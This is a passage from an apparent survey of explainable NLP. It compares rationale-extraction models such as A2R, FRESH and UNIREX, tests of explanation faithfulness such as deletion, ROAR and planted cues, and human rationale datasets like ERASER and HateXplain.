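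Their remedy was a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training penalises the selector when this network predicts too well. Accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6 per cent, while the main predictor still reached 85.3 per cent. Since the two labels were equally common, guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the unselected words still held a good deal of evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, instead made the selector and predictor share the network that reads the text, so that both would depend on the same features.

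Jacovi and Goldberg tested for hidden signals more directly. They trained a new classifier to guess a model's prediction from the mask alone, the list of ones and zeros, without any of the words. They tried this on Lei and colleagues' design and on FRESH, a later method that trains the selector and predictor separately. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Chance | Trained together | Trained separately (FRESH) |
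|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |

The masks carried information about the label in every case, and they carried more when the parts were trained together. Counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features also predicted the label better in the selected text than in the full text. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor used such signals. A mask could also be informative because, for instance, hostile reviewers tend to give their verdict in the last line. But the design doesn't prevent the parts from using these signals as a code, and the results suggest that such signals are usually available.

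### Adding noise to break the code

Storek and colleagues observe that the rationales from these models often fail to convince people, and they also cite Zheng, Booth and colleagues' critique *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2022) on this point. To address the problem, they replace some of the less important words in the rationale with random ones during training. A selector might otherwise use a full stop to signal a positive label to the predictor. If the full stop is often replaced with another word, that signal stops working, and the selector does better by picking words that carry real evidence.

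The method measures a word's importance by its TF-IDF score, which is high when the word is frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. Before training starts, it calculates each word's chance of replacement:

chance for word i = p × n × (m − tᵢ) / Σ(m − t)

Here tᵢ is the word's TF-IDF score, m is the highest score in the text, n is the number of words, and the sum covers all of them. The developer chooses p, the noise level. With p = 0.2 and invented scores, the sentence "The acting is superb" gives:

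| Word | TF-IDF | Chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| acting | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| superb | 0.9 | 0 |

The average chance is 0.2, the same as p, but common words bear most of it. During training, the method then follows these steps for each text:

1. The selector picks a rationale.
2. Each word in the rationale is kept or replaced at random, according to its chance of replacement.
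3. Replacements come from the whole vocabulary, with a preference for words of low importance, because a random "dreadful" in a favourable review would mislead the predictor.
4. The predictor receives the altered rationale, and training continues as usual.

Once training is over, the developer switches the noise off.

Storek and colleagues added this to a version of A2R, a select-then-predict model from 2021. A2R trains an extra predictor that reads the full text, weighted by attention, and encourages the two predictors to agree, which gives the selector a steadier training signal. The new version uses BERT for both the selector and the predictor and always keeps the top-scoring 20 per cent of words. For MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and FEVER, a set of factual claims, it selects whole sentences by averaging the scores of their words. It learns to do this without marked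 rationales.

They also built a new benchmark from existing film reviews, because the website that owned the beer reviews had asked for them to be withdrawn. It has 40,000 reviews for training, 10,000 for validation, and 2,000 with human rationales for testing. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. "Tuned" means that training adjusted the selector's BERT weights, and "fixed" means that it left them at their pretrained values.

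| Dataset | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise | F1, no noise | F1, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New film benchmark, tuned | 82.4 | 87.9 | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| New film benchmark, fixed | 85.0 | 85.8 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| ERASER film reviews | 84.0 | 85.7 | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.1 | 66.4 | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| FEVER | 82.1 | 78.2 | 36.7 | 39.5 |

Agreement with human rationales improved on every dataset. Accuracy rose most with the tuned selector on the new benchmark, which fits the argument that powerful selectors are the most likely to find a code. But without noise, that model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs, so its average of 82.4 probably includes at least one bad run. The best model gained 2.9 points in accuracy and 3.3 in F1 over the fixed selector without noise, which was much more stable. On FEVER, average accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

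The best F1 on the new benchmark is modest. People had marked only 24.4 per cent of the words that the model picked, although it found 52.7 per cent of the marked words. Some of the mismatch comes from the fixed 20 per cent and from inconsistent human annotation. With the noise, the model picked longer and more readable passages in the 20 reviews that Storek and colleagues read, but it sometimes left out common words such as "film" that belonged in the rationale. They add that noise can make training less predictable, and that the word statistics may suit English better than heavily inflected languages such as Czech.

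Comprehensiveness never exceeded 0.05 in any of these tests, with or without noise, meaning that removing the entire rationale lowered the probability of the predicted label by at most five percentage points on average. Film reviews often make the same point many times, which could explain this. Suppose a review praises a film in five places and the selector picks one of them. The model might give the label a probability of 0.95 for the full review and 0.93 with that passage removed, because the other four remain. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.02, even if the chosen passage is a good reason for the label.

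A comprehensiveness of 0.02 doesn't show that a rationale is unfaithful, but it gives no evidence that the selected words mattered more than the rest, because a rationale made of irrelevant words could score the same. Repetition is a less obvious explanation for the low scores on MultiRC and FEVER, which were no higher than 0.02. Storek and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't harm faithfulness, but with scores this close to zero, the measure would barely show any harm.

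Adding noise would do little about the problem in the review of the Iranian film. The rationale is "disappointed", a fairly distinctive word that the method would seldom replace, and "Iran" exerts its influence through the selector, before any noise is added. Misleading correlations between content words would mostly survive for the same reason. The method mainly disrupts codes made of common words and punctuation.

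Brinner and Zarrieß later added noise to A2R in their own tests and found little benefit. On film reviews, the F1 score for agreement with human rationales rose from 0.433 to 0.440. On abstracts of papers about invasive species, it fell from 0.287 to 0.275, and the F1 score for classification fell from 0.654 to 0.618. These results suggest that the gains depend on the setup, but they don't refute the original results because the data and settings were different.

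### Training the parts separately

If a code develops because the selector and predictor train together, an obvious solution is to train them separately, as Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues did in 2020 with FRESH. In *UNIREX* (2022), Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues tested a version in which the developer first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts, then scores the words with integrated gradients and trains a new predictor on only the top-scoring words. Storek and colleagues describe FRESH as a method for data with human rationales, but this version doesn't need them.

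The word scores come from a classifier that never receives feedback from the new predictor, so the two can't adapt to each other. But the masks from FRESH carried some information about the label in Jacovi and Goldberg's test. This can happen because the original classifier has already predicted a label from the full text and the scores explain that prediction. The new predictor can learn any pattern that results.

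Restricting the predictor to a rationale also tends to reduce accuracy. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, Chan and colleagues measured 93.8 per cent accuracy for an ordinary model, 78.8 for FRESH and 79.4 for A2R. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled results from many experiments and found that FRESH made 20 per cent more errors than an ordinary model on one set of film reviews, 50 per cent more on news topics, and no more errors on MultiRC. The networks in these experiments differed, so the figures don't show which method is best. A developer who deploys such a model for its explanations may therefore give more people wrong predictions.

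### Letting the predictor read everything

UNIREX, the method that Chan and colleagues propose, avoids most of this loss by giving the predictor the full text. A second network scores the words, and the top-scoring ones form the rationale. During training, the predictor runs on the full text, on the text without the rationale, and on the rationale alone. Training then reduces a combined loss:

loss = prediction error + α_c × L_comp + α_s × L_suff + α_p × L_plaus

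L_comp is large when the predictor does almost as well without the rationale as with the full text. L_suff is large when the predictor does much worse on the rationale alone. L_plaus measures how much the word scores differ from rationales that people marked. The developer sets the weights α to choose how much each aim counts.

The table shows some of the results on SST. Agreement with human rationales is the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent:

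| Method | Accuracy, % | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, integrated gradients | 93.8 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 |
| FRESH | 78.8 | 0.219 | 0 | 42.1 |
| A2R | 79.4 | 0.283 | 0 | 63.4 |
| A2R, trained on human rationales | 81.3 | 0.290 | 0 | 85.6 |
| UNIREX, trained on human rationales | 93.8 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 |

FRESH and A2R have a sufficiency of zero because their predictors receive only the rationale, so there is no difference to measure. UNIREX matched the ordinary model's accuracy and had the highest comprehensiveness in the table. It also needs few human rationales. Its agreement with human rationales was still around 75 per cent when only 0.5 per cent of the training examples had them.

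The comparison favours UNIREX in two ways. UNIREX is trained directly to score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the same measures used to judge it. Also, the integrated gradients in the table used only 3 steps between the baseline and the real text. With 1,000 steps, comprehensiveness on the same ordinary model rose to 0.278, not far below UNIREX, although the calculation took more than 200 times as long.

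UNIREX also changes what a faithful rationale means. The word-scoring network learns mainly to imitate human rationales, while the predictor learns to depend on the words this network picks. If this works, the model relies on words that people consider good reasons, which may be desirable in itself. But the predictor still receives every other word, so a rationale that omits "Iran" no longer guarantees even that the predictor didn't receive it.

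A select-then-predict model trained on human rationales can select sensible words and still predict the wrong label. One SST sentence calls a film "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", and people marked "bad" and "ridiculous" as the rationale. The version of A2R trained on human rationales selected much the same words, then labelled the sentence positive. The guarantee held, since the predictor received only the rationale, but the rationale didn't explain why the prediction was wrong. High agreement with human rationales didn't reveal the problem either, because that measure ignores the predicted label.

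Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the order of the steps. In their predict-select-verify scheme, the predictor first labels the full text. A selector then looks for a set of words that leads the same predictor to the same label, and the developer can check that it does. The rationale can't reduce accuracy or pass a code to the predictor, because the prediction has already been made. It is evidence for the prediction, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it includes everything the predictor used. A prejudice could therefore still go unnoticed. If "disappointed" alone is enough to produce a negative label, it passes the check even when "Iran" determined the original prediction.

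Brinner and Zarrieß also let the predictor read the full text, but they train a single network to classify the text and score its words at the same time. For each possible label, every word gets a score m between 0 and 1. The method uses these scores to make two altered copies of the text:

kept copy = m × word + (1 − m) × blank

removed copy = (1 − m) × word + m × blank

"Word" and "blank" stand for the embeddings of the real word and of a padding marker, so a word can be removed gradually and training can use ordinary gradients. The network should recognise the label from the kept copy but not from the removed one. Training uses the results to improve the word scores, but the network learns to classify only from the original texts, so in principle the rationales explain its predictions without shaping them.

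They compared this method with five select-then-predict models on film reviews and on the abstracts about invasive species, and reported classification and comprehensiveness scores for four of the five. All four classified less accurately than an ordinary model on both datasets. On film reviews, their comprehensiveness ranged from 0.210 to 0.354, while random word scores got 0.238. Shapley value sampling on an ordinary classifier reached 0.827, and the new method 0.851. These comprehensiveness scores are averages over removing between 5 and 95 per cent of the words, so they are much higher than Storek and colleagues' scores and can't be compared with them. The new method also agreed with human rationales better than any other method that hadn't trained on them, and it classified about as well as the ordinary model.

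As with UNIREX, the models are trained on what the test measures, so their lead in comprehensiveness should be discounted somewhat. The poor results of the four older models are harder to dismiss. Those models were designed to be explainable, but on both datasets most of the attribution methods, applied to an ordinary classifier, matched or beat them on comprehensiveness with no loss of accuracy. The newer methods avoid that loss by dropping the original requirement that the predictor receive only the rationale. A word missing from the rationale can then still influence the predictor directly, so an auditor has to rely on tests of faithfulness.

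## Testing faithfulness by deletion and by planted cues

Researchers cannot check a rationale directly against the model's real reasons for its prediction, because nobody has a list of those reasons. Neither human judgement nor correct labels can replace that list. Researchers instead test for effects that a faithful rationale should have, such as a change in the prediction when they delete the highlighted words. Each test therefore depends on an assumption that connects the effect with faithfulness.

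### Three assumptions behind the tests

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg traced most tests to three assumptions, which they described without necessarily endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this idea to test attention weights. The assumption fails for the two film-review classifiers, one of which relied on "superb" and the other on "Friday". If every favourable review in a test set contains both words and no other review contains either, the classifiers make the same predictions on that set, but a faithful method would have to explain them differently because they rely on different words.

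The prediction assumption holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay much the same when a small edit leaves the prediction unchanged. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) cites research that suggests a counterexample. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learned to ignore most of the text when a review contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Adding a high rating to a favourable review is a small edit that leaves the prediction unchanged, but the model now relies on the rating instead of the praise. A faithful explanation would change, and a test based on the assumption would count that against it.

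The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that violates it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each word should score 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so the two scores should add up to 1, which is impossible if each is 0.

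### Averaging over deletion levels

Deletion tests rest on the linearity assumption, and their results depend on how many words the researcher removes. To avoid choosing a number, many researchers remove the words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and average the falls in the output:

average fall = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top i words)]

The sum runs from i = 1 to N, the number of words. This average, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), measures comprehensiveness when the researcher removes the highest-scoring words first. To measure sufficiency, the researcher removes the lowest-scoring words first, and a smaller average is better.

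Edin and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that has four inputs, all equal to 1. Its output is 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, so the weights are the correct scores. Removing the inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to a comprehensiveness of 0.75. In the opposite order, the drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average to a sufficiency of 0.50.

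### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the model text unlike anything it was trained on. Removing "thin" and "superb" from "Thin plot, superb acting" leaves "plot, acting", which no reviewer would write. If the probability of "favourable" falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the researcher can't tell how much of the fall comes from losing "superb" and how much from the strangeness of what remains. Replacing words with BERT's mask marker doesn't solve this. BERT's pretraining hides only about 15 per cent of the text, while a deletion test may hide all of it, and fine-tuning may reduce the model's ability to handle the marker.

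Another objection is that the tests are partly circular. Occlusion scores a word by deleting it, and comprehensiveness also deletes words to check that score. Edin and colleagues note the criticism that deletion measures are themselves attribution methods, and so may show only how closely another method's results match those of deletion.

In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) extracted a rationale from each text with each of several scoring methods, masked each rationale in turn, and kept the one whose removal changed the model's output most. The chosen rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those from any of six single methods on all four datasets. This was almost certain, because the selection rule was nearly the same as the test of comprehensiveness. The sufficiency results are better evidence, because the rule didn't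 select for sufficiency directly. On that measure, the approach was significantly better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

### Retraining and training with masks

One way to address the problem of unfamiliar text is to retrain the model after deletion, so that it learns from the shortened texts and they are no longer unfamiliar. In this procedure, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the researcher deletes the highest-scoring words from the training texts, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. If the scores are faithful, the model trained without the highest-scoring words should be less accurate.

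*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) lists several faults in this procedure. If a review contains both "superb" and "moving", a model retrained without "superb" may be just as accurate because it learns from "moving", even though the original model relied on "superb". Recursive ROAR, a later version, reduces this problem by recalculating the importance scores after each round of deletion. But it still requires repeated training, and the choice of deleted words can give away the correct label. It also tests new models, so it can't establish whether the explanations of the deployed model are faithful.

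Retraining didn't produce a general ranking of methods. Madsen and colleagues report that in the earlier work with Recursive ROAR, faithfulness depended on the model and the task, and a method could be no better than choosing words at random.

Madsen and colleagues propose training the model to accept masked text from the start:

1. During fine-tuning, half of each batch of texts stays intact. In the other half, the developer masks a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all.
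2. A statistical check compares the model's internal values on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts, to detect inputs that are still unfamiliar.
3. The developer masks the top-scoring words, for instance 10 per cent of the text, recalculates the scores, masks another 10 per cent, and continues until nothing is left. The scores count as faithful only if the model performs worse than it does with random masking.

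A test with RoBERTa on 16 datasets compared nine ways of scoring words. Methods that mask words, such as occlusion, were generally more faithful than gradient methods. Training with masks made the masking methods consistently more faithful and improved some of the gradient methods.

The improvement supports the objection about unfamiliar text, since occlusion seems to have suffered from the same problem as the tests. Occlusion's higher ranking is weaker evidence, because the test itself masks words and so suits methods that do the same. One method searched for the masking order that would score best. The procedure is practical for a developer about to fine-tune a model, but an outside auditor can't apply it to a model somebody else has already trained.

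### Comparing scores across models

Deletion scores also depend on the model, even when the explanations are perfect. Edin and colleagues compare two models whose explanations are both exactly correct. The four-input model above scores 0.75 for comprehensiveness, while the model 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ scores 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it depends mostly on one input.

The best possible score also depends on how the model combines its inputs. Suppose the output is 0.7 if either of two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of two others is present. The best order of removal then scores 0.60. If the model instead needs both inputs in each pair, the best order scores 0.925.

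Chrysostomou and Aletras had adapted an earlier correction that compares the fall with the model's response to a blank input:

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(blank)]

If a model's probability for its prediction is 0.90 on the full text, 0.70 without the rationale and 0.50 on a blank input, the score is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. Dividing by the full drop helps when one model's probability can fall further than another's. But it wouldn't help with the two weighted sums, because both fall from 1 to 0 when all the inputs are removed.

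Edin and colleagues instead use the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal could produce for the same model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both weighted sums now score 1 for comprehensiveness, as they should. Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and even a ten-word text has 3,628,800 orders. A search that keeps only the most promising orders approximates the limits well, but still takes about ten minutes for a 512-token text on BERT.

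The limits vary widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model.

To see what normalising changed, Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after on longer texts. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means that the order stayed the same:

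| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ranking of models often changed a good deal, but the ranking of methods within a model changed little, except for sufficiency on SNLI. A developer who wants the best method for one model can therefore usually rely on the raw scores.

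Comparisons between models are less reliable. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared models by their raw scores. The comparisons of B-cos BERT with ordinary BERT, and of UNIREX with FRESH and A2R, have the same weakness. Some of the higher comprehensiveness in those comparisons may arise because the models rely on fewer words, not because their explanations are more faithful. Normalising the scores also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar text, because the limits used to normalise them come from masked inputs.

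### Planting a cue

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. Bastings and colleagues did this by adding artificial markers to film sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three kinds of cue:

- A single marker determines the label, with one marker for each label.
- The marker determines the label only if another special word is also present.
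- The text contains both markers, and their order determines the label.

To plant a cue, they copied some of the original texts, inserted the markers at random positions, and set the label to match the cue. This made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For cues that involve two words, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that it wouldn't indicate the label by itself.

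They then checked that the models had learned the cue. On test texts where only the cue predicted the label, BERT models trained with the cue were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained without it were 50 per cent accurate, which is chance. On the original test texts, training with the cue lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the cue.

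Finally, they looked for the cue among the top-scoring words. Precision is the share of the top words that belong to the cue, counting one word for the single marker and two for the other cues. The table gives precision on full film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, the older kind of network. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, and integrated gradients used a baseline of mask markers for BERT and unknown-word markers for the LSTM:

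| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

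For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found the cues almost perfectly, while the average of the same gradients did poorly. On Wikipedia comments with the context cue, a reader using the average would have had to check about the top 70 words to find both parts of the cue, compared with only the top two using the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found single-word cues only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

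Other settings made a large difference too. Switching the baseline from mask markers to padding markers cut the precision of integrated gradients from 0.99 to 0.28 for the single cue on film reviews. The best method also depended on the network, since the L2 norm did much worse on the LSTM's two-word cues.

These results conflict with some deletion tests. Wang, Rao and colleagues chose sums over the L2 norm because sums did better on their tests of faithfulness, and Madsen and colleagues ranked masking methods above gradient methods. Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. In most settings, LIME found the cues more reliably when it replaced words with the unknown-word marker than with the mask marker. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT sees the unknown-word marker during fine-tuning but not the mask marker. If so, masking methods would do better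 on a model trained to accept masks.

Planted cues let researchers check an explanation against a known answer, but only for simple cues. The markers were artificial words that fully determined the label in the added texts, whereas a real prejudice may be spread across many ordinary words and shift the prediction only slightly. The experiments also covered only English texts with two labels, and each result came from a single training run. Madsen and colleagues add that because faithfulness depends on the model and the task, the results may not hold for a model trained on unaltered data.

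### Cues that the user doesn't know about

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know which markers to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For instance, a hospital's tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

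A model counted as reliant on the cue if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the linked class more than 85 per cent of the time. Models that switched less than 10 per cent of the time, for every cue and class, served as the comparison. The researchers tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution methods highlight parts of the image.
- Concept methods measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes.
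- Training-example methods rank the training images by their influence on the prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue, the attribution and concept methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The attribution methods also falsely indicated that some models relied on a cue. To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers compared explanations of the reliant and comparison models' predictions on images without the cue. None of the methods could reliably tell the models apart.

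They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect that a model relied on a cue. Only the concept method helped the warned group, and only when the cue was visible.

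Because the study used only images, its results may not apply directly to text. A highlighted word is easier to read than a coloured patch on an X-ray, and text has no close equivalent of a blurred background. But a postcode can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that it indicates a social group. The problem with ordinary images also applies to text, because an attribution method can score only the words it is given. If no review in the sample mentions Friday, highlighting can't show that the model relies on the word "Friday".

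In a workshop paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised the measures in this study. They built artificial heatmaps (images with highlighted regions), some ideal and some random, and applied the measure meant for unknown cues. It rates how similar the explanations of reliant and comparison models are. Ideal heatmaps should therefore score low, but they scored 0.991, barely below the 0.996 for random ones. The measure also uses different units for different kinds of explanation, so researchers can't compare its values across them.

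Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relies on a cue. For each cue they trained 100 reliant models and 100 clean ones on images of simple shapes, used the explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the rest. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance:

| Cue | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
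|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |

The explanations therefore contained information about the cue, some of it even when the image lacked the cue. When the cue was a square, heatmaps of linked-class images without it still scored 0.837. Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see this information.

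This is consistent with the results from Adebayo and colleagues' participants, since an explanation can contain evidence that people don't notice. But it doesn't give practitioners a way to find unknown cues, because the researchers needed 140 models already sorted by whether they relied on a particular cue to train the classifier. A developer who had those models would already know the cue.

### Testing the tests

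Different tests can favour different explanations of the same model, so researchers have begun to test the tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure for this, called diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = probability that the test gives u a higher score than v, when u is more faithful than v

To calculate it, researchers need pairs of explanations for which they already know which one is more faithful. For word scores, they can pair a method's output with random scores. This is a weak check, because a test could easily rank random scores lower and still fail to separate two reasonable methods.

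Random text makes little sense as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations another way in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They gave two copies of a language model different false facts, for instance that the capital of France is Berlin or that it is London. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is therefore faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time.

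One study applied seven tests of written explanations to two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on four tasks. No test scored significantly better than chance (0.5) on every task with both models. The most reliable test, which rewords the explanation and checks whether the answer changes, scored above chance in all eight combinations of model and task, but significantly so in only five. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

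Some tests gave very different results on the two models. One test replaces the model's reasoning with dots and measures the change in the answer's probability. On fact-checking questions it reached 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so with Gemma the test usually rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful.

The dots test scored much lower on the same questions, at 0.008, when it recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed instead of using probabilities. Many of the failures were probably ties rather than cases where the test ranked the wrong explanation higher. A yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same mark, and the formula counts a tie as a failure.

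These results depend on whether the false facts changed the model's reasoning. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put these facts in the prompt. They checked whether each copy of the model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The copies nearly always did this for fact-checking, but they did it less than half the time for the analogy task. The analogy results may therefore be weak evidence about the faithfulness tests, and the fact-checking results are stronger evidence.

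Work from 2026 also questions tests that only look for agreement between an explanation and an answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model's answer can follow logically from its stated intermediate steps even if the model reached it by a shortcut. Its stricter test changes those steps and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes concepts inside the network that are active in both the model's reasoning and its prediction, then measures how far the answer's probability falls. Sun also includes a framework for checking how reliable tests of step-by-step reasoning are.

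### What a good score means in practice

Suppose a developer measures a comprehensiveness of 0.55 on a set of test reviews. To interpret this number, the developer needs to know the comprehensiveness of random word scores and the range possible for that model. If 0.55 is well above random and close to the highest possible score, the highlighted words are among those whose removal most affects the model's prediction. That is a good reason to use the explanation method on this model and similar texts, especially if the model can handle masked input.

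A high faithfulness score on one model isn't a good reason to use the method on another, as the difference between BERT and the LSTM shows. The score is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the prediction that a user disputes. Nor does a high score mean that the method will find prejudice, since faithfulness scores didn't predict how well a method would detect it in tests on social bias.

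A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can get more useful evidence by planting a similar one. For example, before auditing a loan model for reliance on postcodes, the developer could add invented postcodes to some of the training texts, link them to refusals, and confirm that a test model learns the connection. The best attribution method for the audit is the one that most reliably ranks the invented postcodes as most important. Adebayo and colleagues' guidance on visible cues suggests then using that method on the real model to explain the refusal label for texts that contain postcodes.

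## Comparing machine rationales with human ones

Overlap with human rationales, the usual measure of plausibility, depends on who marked the text and what the researchers asked them to mark.

### Collecting human rationales

The seven datasets in ERASER come from separate projects with different instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators explained why a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. If it followed, they had to mark at least one word in the first sentence. If it contradicted the first, they had to mark at least one word in each. If it did neither, they were allowed to mark words only in the second. A machine rationale for "neither" that includes a word from the first sentence will therefore count as partly wrong, even if the model relied on that word.

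Some projects asked annotators to mark enough evidence to justify the label, and others asked them to mark all of it. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark everything relevant in film reviews, because earlier annotators had marked only some of the evidence. The earlier marks covered about 7 per cent of the text in one set of reviews, while complete marks covered 19 per cent in another. For articles about medical trials, they hired four medical professionals, who took an average of 31 minutes per article.

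*PALRACE* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, let its 179 annotators, all Chinese students, mark at most five words per passage as a rationale. At least a week later, participants answered the questions with only the marked words visible, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Few other projects test whether a human rationale is enough for a person to answer the questions.

Written rationales can be much worse than highlights. CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, has both kinds, but ERASER uses only the highlights. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that 119 of 1,221 questions had the same written explanation, "Rivers flow trough valleys", which seemed to fit only one of them.

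Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, the standard collection for hate speech, from 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts. They tried out 621 crowd workers and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and named any groups it targeted. If most of them called it hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 words out of 23 on average. Some of these workers had not labelled the post themselves, so they were explaining someone else's decision.

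The researchers averaged the workers' highlights, so a word that one of three workers marked gets a score of 0.33. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses such averages. Normal posts have no highlights, which matters for finding bias.

### How far annotators agree

Annotators leave most words unmarked, so simple agreement looks high even when they mark at random. If two people each mark 10 random words out of 100, they will agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly words that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

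kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 95 words instead, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.72. DeYoung and colleagues reported these averages:

| Dataset | What they compared | Texts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Three annotators with their majority | 199 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Two annotators with their majority | 96 | 0.71 |
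| e-SNLI | Three annotators with their majority | 9,807 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | Research team with existing marks | 24 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Research team with existing marks | 99 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Research team with existing marks | 100 | 0.62 |

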